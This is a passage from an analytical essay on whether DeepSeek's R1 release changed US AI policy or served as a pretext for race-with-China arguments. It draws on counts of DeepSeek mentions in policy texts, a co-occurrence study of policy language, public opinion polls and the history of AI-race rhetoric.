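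The two measures that DeepSeek clearly caused are also the least like racing, because neither speeds up American laboratories or slows down Chinese ones. An analyst who accepts both the second and third definitions can call either a ban on chip sales or its repeal a step in the race, so no chip policy could count as evidence against the claim.

### Counting words

No one appears to have published a count of how often bills, hearings or the Congressional Record mention DeepSeek. One reason is that the government publishes hearing transcripts between two months and two years after a hearing. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of 16,130 congressional hearings built from these transcripts, stops in April 2022.

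A raw count of DeepSeek mentions would also mislead. Someone who works on policy in Washington wrote in their newsletter, From the New World, that they never heard DeepSeek mentioned there in 2024. Mentions could therefore only rise, whether or not anyone's position changed. The better measure is the share of AI hearings in which speakers describe AI as a race with China, compared between 2024 and 2025.

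The measures in the four-test table do allow a small count that anyone can repeat. Nine of them have official texts or notices in which one can look for "DeepSeek" or "High-Flyer":

- the January 2025 orders
- the early device bans
- the announcement ending the diffusion rule
- Lutnick's statement on CAISI
- the H200 rule
- the permitting order
- the Action Plan
- section 1532 of the defence act
- the order on state laws

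The names appear in two of the nine measures, the device bans and section 1532. The other three measures are the Paris refusal, the absence of talks, and the H20 requirement, which the government imposed by letter to Nvidia. The nine are prominent measures rather than a random sample, so the result is weak evidence about the hundreds of minor bills.

H.R. 1121, its Senate companion, and the Protection Against Foreign Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Act all name DeepSeek and would restrict use of its products. The last would stop federal contractors from using DeepSeek on government contracts, according to the Office of Senator Cassidy (2025). Readers could look for other such bills in American Action Forum's list of federal AI legislation.

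#### Studies of policy language

Researchers have studied race language in US policy, but none of the available studies compares the months before R1 with the months after. The most technical is by Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, who mapped which words occur together in American, European and Chinese policy documents from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through each text and scored each pair of words with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

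NPMI = ln[p(x,y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. If "AI" appears in 20% of windows and "China" in 5%, they would appear together in 1% by chance, which gives a score of zero. If they actually appear together in 4%, the score is 0.43.

In the American texts, the best-connected words were "risk", "AI", "right", "privacy" and "automated system". "Safety" was most closely linked to "robustness" and "reliability". None of these words is about rivalry. But the corpus includes Biden's Order 14110, and Guo and Zhang pooled all three years, so the average could hide a change of tone in 2025. Splitting the American documents at 27 January 2025 and recalculating the score for "AI" and "China" would directly test whether the language changed, but it would not separate DeepSeek's effect from Trump's.

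*从技术到权力* (Cai and Wang, 2026), an article on the logic of Trump's AI strategy, cites a text analysis with the same problem. The analysis found more confrontation and less discussion of governance in his second term, as one would expect from the election alone.

Other work shows that the language was already common before R1. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the recurring understandings in them. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 American speech acts that presented AI as a security matter calling for exceptional treatment. They submitted the article in November 2024, two months before the DeepSeek shock, but revised it afterwards.

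*What Washington Says About AGI* is the widest survey of Congress, but it is informal. It used one AI model to look up every member's public statements on AI and another to score them from 0, for no mention of China, to 100, for treating rivalry with China as all that matters. Most members with a record on AI mentioned China, and the most conservative were more likely to talk only about China. The models found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The author warns that the scores are noisy, and they cover a single point in time, well after R1's release.

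### Polls

Most American adults already supported banning AI exports to hostile countries before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In December 2024, Axios (2024) reported that 62% supported such a ban and that three in five expected AI to help the country compete.

Two polls followed within weeks of the selloff. Issues & Insights' *A 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025) reported that a majority feared losing the AI lead to China and wanted more government investment. But ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2502037* (2025), a February survey of 2,076 people, found that 40% had heard of ChatGPT but not DeepSeek. With so many people unaware of DeepSeek, public pressure is unlikely to have pushed Congress to act.

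Later surveys measured other things. In spring 2025, 37% of respondents to a RAND survey called American leadership in AI "critical" (Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*, 2026). In September 2025, only 15% of those surveyed were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years (Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race*, 2025). By July 2026, when Pew Research Center asked who was ahead, 36% chose China and 12% the United States. In the same survey, 43% thought American leadership was very or extremely important (EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*).

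The questions in these polls differ too much to show whether confidence began to decline with R1. A poll that asked 2,000 people the same question in December 2024 and again in February 2025 could have detected a shift of about three percentage points, but none of these polls did so.

### Easier to argue, or a pretext?

Analysts who wrote in the first weeks mostly played down the event. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* judged that it fell short of a true Sputnik moment, partly because DeepSeek still relied on American hardware. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described alarm but no turning point. Both papers assessed the technology and the competition, and were written too early to assess Washington's response.

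The best case that DeepSeek mattered is that it made it easier to argue that China was close behind. Before R1, legislators making that argument had to rely on forecasts, but afterwards they could point to a product that colleagues could download. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that the impact had "caught Washington off guard", although DeepSeek's research was public (Fist). Akin's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025) summarises the hearing, which was called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". A few months later, R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) called the race with China the dominant concern about AI in Congress.

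An effect of this kind would not show up in the timing test. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order, but he might have faced more resistance if critics of safety rules couldn't have pointed to R1. A New York Times opinion article, reprinted by The Nightly, concluded from R1 that America's approach to AI safety and regulation "was largely nonsense", a claim that was much harder to make in December 2024, before R1 came out.

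If acceleration became easier to argue for, though, it should have won more votes. In July 2025, at the height of Congress's concern about China, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against restraining state AI laws. The funding response also appears smaller than the one after Sputnik. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* (2025), National Science Foundation funding tripled within a year of the 1957 launch, and Washington created NASA and the agency that became DARPA. After DeepSeek, the foundation's largest grant for open models was $75 million. R1 also helped both sides of the argument over chip controls, so some of its effects on the debate must have cancelled out.

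The case that DeepSeek was a pretext starts with the fact that warnings about losing an AI race to China predate it. Ted Cruz warned against ceding AI leadership to China in 2016, according to Roll Call. Transformer traces AI companies' use of the argument to 2017, when Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in funding. In 2024, a website funded by a16z warned that California's safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

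The argument that the US must beat China in AI was already prominent just before the selloff. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China made a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI its top recommendation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Biden, in his farewell address on 15 January 2025, insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. Six days later Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer why people invoke China: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

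Transformer discloses that its main funder also backs work on AI risk, which gives it a stake in this dispute. The history it presents also proves less than it may seem to, because new evidence can strengthen an old and self-interested argument, and R1 was new evidence that a Chinese laboratory could come close to the frontier. For chip sales, Phenomenal World (2025) offers a rival to the pretext theory that does not depend on rhetoric. It attributes the looser policy to American technology companies that had reached the limit of what they could earn under the controls and wanted markets abroad. QOSHE's year-end review, *How Profit Beat Out Geopolitics in the AI Race* (2025), makes the same judgement in its title.

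Comparing what people asked for before and after R1 can help test whether DeepSeek was a pretext. If it was, their requests should be the same, with a new reason attached. OpenAI fits this pattern, since it had published most of its proposals a week before R1 came out. So does From the New World's observation that Washington's talking points "stayed the same," with a focus on export controls and infrastructure. The ban on DeepSeek does not fit, because nobody in Congress had proposed it before January 2025.
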